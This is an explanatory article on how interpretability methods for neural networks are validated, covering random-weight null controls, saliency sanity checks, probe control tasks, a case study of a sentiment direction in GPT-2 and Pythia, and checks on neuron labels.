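# How interpretability methods for neural networks are validated and how quickly they mature

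## What interpretability methods look at and what they claim

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it runs, sometimes change them, and report what some part of the network represents or computes. For example, they might report that a certain direction in a language model's internal space represents positive or negative sentiment, or that nine components together complete a film review. Claims that sound alike can rest on very different amounts of evidence, so readers need some idea of what the researchers looked at to judge whether to believe them.

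### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still vary with the input.

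Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. It starts out as an entry in a lookup table, the token's embedding, and then runs through the whole model as a sum: each layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result. After layer L the stream equals

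embedding + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + (attention 2 + MLP 2) + … + (attention L + MLP L).

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, so that the model can use a sentence's subject when it processes a later verb. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the fact that the stream is a running sum among the properties that make transformers suited to analysis. Analysts can split the sum into the contributions of separate components if they treat a rescaling step in each layer as fixed.

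Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers exactly, as often as they like, but reading them explains little about how the network works. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model on which researchers often try out their methods, keeps 768 numbers per token at each of twelve layers. A hundred tokens therefore produce more than 900,000 numbers in the residual stream alone, none of them labelled. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Those mechanisms can be odd. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum people do on a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms where a person might use simple carries, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. They also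 mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Checking for correct answers on a test set would not have revealed either mechanism.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which complicates interpreting a network one neuron at a time. Researchers disagree about how much this undermines the labels they give to neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another, and a later layer can still distinguish the three features as long as only one is present at a time. If the plane's two axes are neurons, each neuron responds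 to at least two of the features. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature, and methods meant to untangle superposition can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

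### What each kind of method takes in and gives back

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One input and the network's output for it | A score for each pixel or token, meant to show how much it mattered |
| Probe | Activations from many inputs, with a label on each input | A small classifier that reads the labelled property from activations |
| Neuron label | The inputs on which one neuron is most active | A short description, such as "words of praise" |
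| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text, without labels | A dictionary of directions, called latents, a few of which add up to each activation |
| Circuit analysis | A task, pairs of contrasting inputs, and the means to overwrite activations | A subset of components and connections said to carry out the task |
| Plain-language reader | An activation, usually with a question about it | A sentence about what the activation contains |

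A saliency map usually comes from a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. It shows which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not what happens between input and output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into hidden layers. Like a thermometer reading, a probe's result doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on what was measured.

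Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods that start from a concept and look for the parts of the network that match it, such as probes, from methods that first take the network apart and then try to work out what the parts are for, such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers using probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. With sparse autoencoders they can find things nobody expected, but they have to name what they find afterwards, and the name may be wrong. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that quite different dictionaries can do this about equally well. A good score therefore doesn't show that a particular dictionary is the one the network uses.

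Circuit analysis depends more heavily on intervention than other families of interpretability methods. Researchers replace a component's activation, for example with its value from a different input, and measure how the output changes. They exclude components from the proposed circuit if replacing their activations makes little difference.

Methods that describe activations in plain language generally use a language model to do it. A researcher inserts an activation from one run into a prompt that asks for a description of it, or trains a model to answer questions about activations. One argument for this approach is what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model interpreting itself may be able to use internal variables that outside observation does not reliably recover. The output of these methods is probably also the easiest to mistake for an explanation,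 because it is a fluent sentence. The survey criticizes the field more generally for focusing more on whether people find an explanation understandable than on whether it matches the mechanism.

### How much a finding can claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association concerns whether A goes along with B. Intervention concerns whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions are about a single case: for this very input, would changing A have changed B? Evidence at one level does not license a claim at the next, and Joshi and colleagues apply this rule to findings about network internals. Somebody who has to rely on a finding will want to know a few further things, most of which the evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues covers. Put together, they give a ladder of six claims:

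1. The property can be read from the activations.
2. The network uses it.
3. These components produce the behaviour.
4. The account is complete.
5. It holds on new inputs.
6. It helps someone do a task.

Each claim is generally more demanding than the one before it, though usefulness is partly separate. For example, a probe can work well as an alarm even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects.

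### One sentiment direction, taken up the ladder

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small and several Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, represent sentiment. Their basic prompts were film reviews built from a template. Half were positive, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model should continue with a word like "great". The other half used a negative adjective and verb. At each layer, they looked for a direction that separates the activations for positive adjectives from those for negative ones. The simplest of their five methods averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Multiplying an activation by this direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives a single value,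 the sentiment reading.

**The property can be read from the activations.** The evidence is that the readings predict sentiment in text that was not used to fit the direction. Tigges and colleagues took readings on general web text and had GPT-4 classify the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of readings. The readings matched GPT-4's labels for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on how the direction was fitted. Humans checked the labels only briefly, and the test covers only extreme readings, where a sentiment direction should do best. A small test with negation is harder in one respect, because the negated word alone suggests the wrong sentiment. In phrases like "Don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and the tenth layer in 78% to 100% of 27 examples.

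Sentiment can be decoded from a model's activations. As *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains for emotions, a probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether pushing activations along the same direction would change the emotional content of the generated text.

To show that a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and compare the effect on the output with that of changing random directions. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and replaced only the part of one prompt's activation that lies along the sentiment direction with the corresponding part from the other. On template prompts, this always reversed the model's verdict when they used the best direction and never did when they used a random one. They also erased the sentiment direction from every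 token at every layer of the largest Pythia model while it classified one-sentence reviews from the human-rated Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Accuracy fell to 62% from 100%, where it started because they kept only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model lost roughly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

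This is strong evidence for that direction in that model, but it does not carry over to every direction from which sentiment can be read. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), probes for emotion recovered much information about sentiment, but on SST-2, a two-label version of the same Stanford reviews, none of the effects of erasing their directions remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On a set of tweets, all four did. The term "the sentiment direction" is also somewhat ambiguous, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best steers the model towards it. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the two differed for sentiment and truthfulness in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in one series of tests. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference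 between averages.

**These components produce the behaviour.** In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the film-review task to nine attention heads. Some read from the adjective and the verb and write sentiment information to the last occurrence of "movie"; others read from all three words and write to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Swapping the circuit's activations at the adjective and the verb for those from an opposite review flipped 97% of the verdicts. Swapping only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%.

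Ideally, two tests support a claim of this kind. Removing the components should destroy the behaviour, and keeping them while disabling everything else should preserve it. Barez and colleagues add that the results should be compared with the same tests on random sets of the same size, and that unrelated behaviour should stay intact. Even then, Joshi and colleagues would object to calling the result *the* circuit, because showing that one set of components can shift the output doesn't rule out other routes through the network that may also be able to shift it.

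Tigges and colleagues do not claim that their account is complete. They concentrated on attention heads, studied the MLPs much less, and think they probably missed some of the circuitry. Their results also suggest this, because the large Pythia model still classified 62% of reviews correctly after they removed the sentiment direction from every token and layer, so something else was helping. They also found that the model was collecting the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark after it, which few people would have predicted without experiments. Erasing the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of the loss from erasing it everywhere.

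To claim that an account is complete, researchers need to measure how much of the behaviour it fails to reproduce. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Later evidence suggests that the single direction for sentiment is also incomplete. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the shared sentiment direction and could still decode information about how a text uses its sentiment.

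**It holds on new inputs.** Tigges and colleagues fitted directions on a template, then tested them on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford reviews. The best direction flipped 100% of verdicts on the template but 53.5% on the reviews. A direction from a simple clustering method dropped from 72.7% to 14.8%. These figures are on the favorable side because the researchers reported the best result across layers. A random direction flipped only 0.6%, so some of the effect clearly carried over from the template. But the template results greatly overstated how well the directions control sentiment in ordinary reviews.

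Steering results can also depend on the texts used. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, one intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. Evidence for this claim has to come from inputs that differ in wording, topic and source from those used to find the direction, and ideally someone other than the method's inventors should choose them.

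**It helps someone do a task.** Barez and colleagues propose measuring this as the share of people's predictions about a model's behaviour that are correct when they have the explanation, minus the share that are correct without it. For the sentiment direction, one could show two groups of people the same reviews, give only one group the readings, and ask both what the model will answer. Tigges and colleagues ran no test of this kind. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* comes closest, with an engineering test that used emotion readings to correct a model's sentiment predictions. The readings improved some predictions, but on Amazon reviews they did not consistently beat a correction based only on the model's margin between the two answers, which requires no interpretability method.

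A paper's wording often shows which claim it is making. "Is decodable from" means that a property is readable, and "mediates" describes the effects of an intervention, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" suggest stronger claims. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% could be taken as a stronger claim than the method supported. Language models did the annotation and humans checked part of it, but their agreement was only moderate. When the researchers stopped counting certain conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They also warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable, because many authors use "encodes" as shorthand for "is decodable from". Readers from outside the field have no way of knowing about this shorthand.

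### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the degree to which a method measures what its users say it measures. A method can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a saliency method always draws the same map for the same photograph, a sharp outline of a bird, and still draws it after someone scrambles the network's weights so that the network can no longer recognise anything. The maps agree perfectly, but they are useless for explaining what the network learned, because they come from the edges in the photograph. Barez and colleagues note that some real saliency methods are similarly insensitive to the network's parameters.

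In the sentiment study, the five fitting methods found similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Their similarity ranged from 72.6% to 99.1%, where 100% means identical, compared with at most 2.4% for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that all five approximate one underlying direction, which may well be right. But all five were fitted to the same adjectives in the same template. If the positive words also happened to be more common than the negative ones, for example, the methods could have found a direction for word frequency and still agreed. The support for validity comes from the tests on web text and the interventions, which the direction could have failed but mostly passed.

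Poor reliability, however, also counts against a method's validity. If two runs that differ only in their random seed give incompatible explanations of the same network, at least one explanation is wrong.

### The order in which to check

The checks vary a lot in cost, and it makes sense to begin with the ones that can settle the matter early. Barez and colleagues recommend fixing the scope and the baselines before applying the method at all. A careful reader could go on from there roughly as follows:

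1. Pin down the claim: which model, which layer, which inputs, and which of the six claims the authors are making.
2. Look for a null control, the same analysis on a network that lacks the structure in question, such as one with random weights. If the results look much the same, there is little reason to continue.
3. See whether the finding survives other random seeds, reasonable changes of settings and paraphrased inputs.
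4. Test any label on fresh examples, including some on which the label predicts that nothing should happen.
5. Look for an intervention, with random directions or random components of the same size for comparison, and for a figure on how much of the behaviour remains unexplained.
6. Find out how the method does on networks whose mechanism researchers already know, or in which they have planted a behaviour, and count its false alarms along with its hits.
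7. Move to inputs unlike the ones that produced the finding.
8. Give the result to the people who are supposed to use it, and compare them with people who have only the simplest alternative.

Researchers can't check a finding about a deployed model against a known correct answer. Their confidence in it therefore has to rest on how accurate the method was on networks where they could check, and on the assumption that it is similarly accurate on the deployed model.

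## Running the method on a network with nothing to find

An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing, so we know in advance that an interpretability method should find no learned mechanism in it. If the method reports one anyway, the result is an artefact of the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) named such results after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

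### How to run the control

A null control repeats a finished analysis and changes only the weights.

1. Fix the inputs, the layer, the settings and the number that sums up the result, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out text.
2. Build a network with the same architecture and draw its weights at random, as developers do before training starts.
3. Run the whole analysis again from the beginning. This includes training a new probe, because the old one would fail on the new activations for trivial reasons.
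4. Repeat this with other random seeds.
5. Compare the trained network's score with the scores of the random ones.

For the comparison, *Dead Salmons* recommends a standard test. If B is the number of random networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw, equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

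A p-value doesn't measure how much training contributed, so researchers also need to compare effect sizes. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares pretrained models that read recordings of brain activity with copies that have random weights. On one task, a pretrained model scored 0.836 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and a random copy scored 0.835. On another set of recordings, a different pretrained model scored 0.793 and three random copies averaged 0.691. Training clearly helped there, but it accounted for only about a third of the margin over guessing, and the architecture and the fitted classifier accounted for the rest.

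### Saliency maps that survived scrambled weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early use of this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They worked with image classifiers, the largest of which was Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 steps, block by block from the output back, until no learned weights remained. After each step they redrew the saliency map and measured its similarity to the original. In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to labels should look different from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

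Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed.

For Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, if the calculation included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. But a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more blocks were randomized, because the method in effect multiplies the gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. Adebayo and colleagues also showed why edges appear without any learning. In a network with one small random filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only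 on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch of sky and changes at the outline of a wing.

Later work made both passes and failures on these tests harder to interpret. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed, so the result depends partly on the data. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy method scores well because its maps never resemble one another. Randomising only the top layers also leaves some statistics of the activations nearly unchanged, so a low-noise method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a map is correct, but a method can still be ruled out if its maps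 don't depend on the weights at all.

Both tests have become fairly routine. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists them among its evaluation measures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses layer-by-layer randomisation to test the maps from its own new architecture. The design has also improved. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies models of the Earth's weather and climate, randomises all weights at once with five seeds and compares the random networks with each other as well as with the trained one. The similarity between two random networks shows how much resemblance to expect when neither has learned anything.

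### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may learn the task on its own. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "cat" might be tag 7 wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

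| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes scored about equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags.

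Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors. Linear probes read parts of speech from the untrained network with 96.3% accuracy and from ELMo's second layer with 96.6%, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words, so the probe on ELMo must have used other information to reach nearly the same accuracy. Therefore, if a probe is no more accurate on a trained network than on a random one, that doesn't prove the trained network lacks the property.

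*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises control tasks, arguing that they are too unlike language because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on the activations.

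Researchers now fit the control to the shortcut they are worried about, though Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted from a model's activations whether it would succeed at a task. Success rates differed between positions in the text, so a probe could have scored well just by identifying the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

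### Dead salmons and six hundred tests

*Dead Salmons* extends the argument from saliency maps and probes to interpretability in general. Its first example uses BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer they extracted principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some components in various layers did, with p below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

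The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. Suppose an analyst tests 50 components in each of 12 layers, or 600 in total. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the analyst should expect 600 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms, even in a network with nothing to find. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the false alarms will tend to cluster and may look like a region devoted to sentiment.

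The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 600 = 0.000083. A correlation must then reach about 0.23 to pass, and the chance of even one false alarm among the 600 tests is at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an analyst reports. According to *Dead Salmons*, its weak correlations would probably not survive either correction.

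Suppose the same analyst trains a probe on a pretrained network and classifies 70% of 1,000 held-out reviews correctly. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is more than 12 standard errors above chance and remains significant after correction for 600 tests. The analyst then repeats the work on 20 random networks, which average 69%, with five reaching 70% or more. The pretrained network's advantage is 20 points over guessing but only one point over the random networks, and the p-value against them is (1 + 5) / (20 + 1) = 0.29. Correcting for multiple tests didn't help because the analyst was still using guessing as the baseline.

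Random networks can score this well because they still give each word its own vector. The average of a sentence's vectors preserves a rough record of which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn from labelled reviews that "terrible" predicts a negative review.

With 20 random networks, the p-value can never fall below 0.048, so passing a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers would take at least 239. The analyst can use fewer by comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one, which requires only a single test.

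*Dead Salmons* reports a similar pattern for the real BERT. With 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies, sentiment probes on every pretrained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The sentiment result probably understates what BERT learned, because averaging over a sentence preserves information about which words appear but blurs whatever the model computes from their order. It doesn't contradict the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues reported, since their main evidence came from interventions on different models.

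### Four ways for an explanation to go wrong

*Dead Salmons* separates four failures that people often lump together as "fragility":

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another seed, dataset or setting, or the analyst ran many tests without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a network stores sentiment along a curve, no straight direction will describe it well.
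- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when two different circuits both account for one behaviour.
- **Mismatch between quantity and claim.** The analyst measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for instance by reporting that a probe can decode sentiment as evidence that the network computes it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null controls address much of the mismatch. Neither shows which of several well-fitting explanations is right, and *Dead Salmons* treats this as the deepest problem.

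Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation must answer about the network, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they score errors. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error over the questions q,

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures the difference between two answers. For a linear sentiment probe, the questions are "what is the sentiment label for this activation?", the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and D is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. If the lowest achievable L is still high, the explanation is misspecified. If several candidates share the lowest value, the data don't identify one, and the researchers should report the whole set. They should also give a range of uncertainty, as a clinical trial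 would, and name the null controls they used.

Researchers using this scheme can still choose questions that favour a pet explanation, but they must disclose the choice. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and recommends the reporting habits more firmly than the notation. These habits seem worth adopting whether or not one accepts the wider theory. The paper's own experiments cover only three probing tasks on two small models, and its claims about other methods rely on earlier studies, including one of sparse autoencoders on random networks.

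### Random networks are not empty

A serious objection is that a positive result on a random network may not be an error. The network still receives real inputs, and its architecture passes on much of what they contain, so if a probe finds parts of speech there, the information may well be present.

The objection is correct, and *Dead Salmons* largely concedes it. Much of the part-of-speech information is already available from the individual words and survives a pass through random layers. An experiment with place names found a similar pattern. The researchers kept the learned embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, randomised the rest of the network 100 times, and used probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and the last layer of the random networks still accounted for about 38%. The pretrained model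 did somewhat better, and by its final layers the difference was far larger than the variation between random networks. Its layers therefore added some geographic information, but much of what a probe finds there comes from the embeddings.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case. Some researchers test whether language models can observe their own processing by disturbing a model's activations and asking the model where the disturbance was. Rubin and colleagues showed nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, which has public training checkpoints, and added a vector to its activations at one of them. They then used a probe at the end of the prompt to identify the sentence. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels and 11.1% for guessing. This is a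 true positive, because the disturbance did happen and attention with random weights carries traces of it to later positions. In a separate test with random networks, the probe could still detect these traces 256 tokens later, though less accurately.

After training, the model itself named the right sentence 89.6% of the time. But the information it needed was easily accessible, and some of it was present before the model had learned anything. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task need not imply that the model has broader access to its own computation, though they do not rule out introspection.

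Whether a positive result on a random network is a mistake depends on the claim. A property may be readable from the activations of both the trained and the random network, but claiming that the model learned to represent it requires a difference between the two. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brain responses, calls its random models a "matched reference". Comparing trained models with them shows how much training adds to what the architecture, tokenization and fitted readout already provide.

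### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising everything is a blunt test, and researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| All weights | Did training contribute to the result at all? |
| All weights except the embeddings | Do the later layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| The weights of one block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
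| The axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | Is there anything special about single neurons, or would any set of directions do? |
| The amount of training, by using an early checkpoint | Was the property there from the start, or did it appear during training? |
| The labels, by shuffling them among the examples | How well does the analysis score when labels and activations are unrelated? |

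Rotating a layer's activations preserves all distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe should do equally well afterward. The rotation can therefore test claims about individual neurons, but not claims about information in the layer as a whole.

Shuffling the labels is the simplest control, and it is easy to overrate. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on tasks that compare numbers scored below 0.56 with shuffled labels, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the same tasks, probes on the untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89 with the real labels. These probes had probably learned a value for each number from its token, since individual numbers appeared in both the training and the test examples. Someone who ran only the shuffled-label control would have concluded that the model compares the numbers.

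The prompt's text alone may also be enough to predict the answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that replaces the model's activations with counts of short letter sequences from the prompt. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), probes on a model with 70 billion weights predicted which prompts would derail it, with a peak accuracy of 0.866. From layer 16 onward, they beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that had never produced those responses. That probe reached an accuracy of 0.72, apparently because the troublesome prompts were more ambiguous. The difference of about 14 points is better evidence about the large model than the 0.866.

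Some findings pass this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in single dimensions of three language models, then repeated the search on random versions. None of 175 candidates met the threshold in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 on average and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The researchers attribute the random models' scores to similarities between the input embeddings, but they used only one random seed.

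A random network is the wrong comparison for claims about what a later stage of training changed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the change with the variation between repeated runs of the same training method, and warns against using the variation measured for a different method. Fine-tuning on examples changed the internal structure by about 16 standard deviations in the main analysis, whereas the change from a form of reinforcement learning stayed within the normal variation.

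Methods that answer in plain language also need to be able to answer that a network has learned nothing. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers gave Claude the weights of small networks, some of them untrained, and asked what task each had learned. Every prompt used the same wording to allow "untrained / random weights" as an answer. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, the answer comes from its expectations and not from the weights.

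## Checking that a label fits a neuron

A finding that passes a null control depends on something the network learned, but a researcher can still describe it incorrectly. The simplest description is a label for one neuron, such as "words of praise". Researchers label the latents of sparse autoencoders in the same way, so the same checks apply to them.

### How a neuron gets its label

Labelling usually takes three steps:

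1. Run a large collection of inputs through the network and keep those on which the neuron is most active.
2. Have a person or a language model look at them and propose a description.
3. Use the description to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

Network Dissection, an early automated version for image models, combines the last two steps. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, it marks the image regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 1%, while a separate model marks where each concept, such as "lamp", appears. A concept's score is the area where the two sets of marks overlap divided by the total area they cover. The method labels the neuron with the highest-scoring concept, so it can't find a concept that isn't on its list.

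For language models, the standard method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 some passages and one neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates the neuron. Using only that explanation, a model then guessed the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the explanation is useless. Squaring the score gives the share of the variance that the guesses account for, so at a score of 0.7 they account for about half.

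The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, 1.7% had explanations that scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and those with the highest activations, but only 0.2% did on random passages alone.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter reading in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that fit the label and on no others. There are two ways for this to fail:

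- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron is active. It is low if the label is too broad.
- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label. It is low if the label is too narrow.

They found high error rates even among the OpenAI explanations with the best scores.

Other researchers report plain classification accuracy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the average over 100 neurons, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was between 0.565 and 0.667 for ordinary models and 0.866 for a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. All such automated scores are noisy because they depend on the model that writes the labels and the model that scores them.

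### A label that fits only the top examples

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 passages through a model, and one neuron is active on 400 of them. The 20 passages with the highest activations are all recipes for bread or cake, so the researcher labels the neuron "baking". But most of the other 380 are chemistry protocols, dosage instructions and directions for mixing paint. The table compares this label with two broader ones. All three labels fit all of the top 20 passages. For simplicity, the correlation treats the neuron as either active or inactive.

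| Label | Passages that fit | Active among them | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baking" | 150 | 120 | 80% | 30% | 0.48 |
| "Amounts to measure out" | 500 | 360 | 72% | 90% | 0.80 |
| "Practical information" | 4,000 | 396 | 9.9% | 99% | 0.25 |

"Baking" misses 280 of the 400 active passages. "Practical information" covers nearly all of them, but only because it covers so much else.

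If the researcher had tested "baking" only on the top 20 passages and 20 random ones, about one of the random passages would have activated the neuron, and probably none would have been about baking. The correlation would have been about 0.95, compared with 0.48 over the whole collection.

The choice of text collection can also produce a misleading label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated a given neuron in several collections of text. Within one collection, the top sentences often shared an obvious pattern, but in another collection the same neuron's top sentences shared a different one. Someone with only one collection would have had a convincing label and no hint that anything was wrong. The same happened with combinations of neurons.

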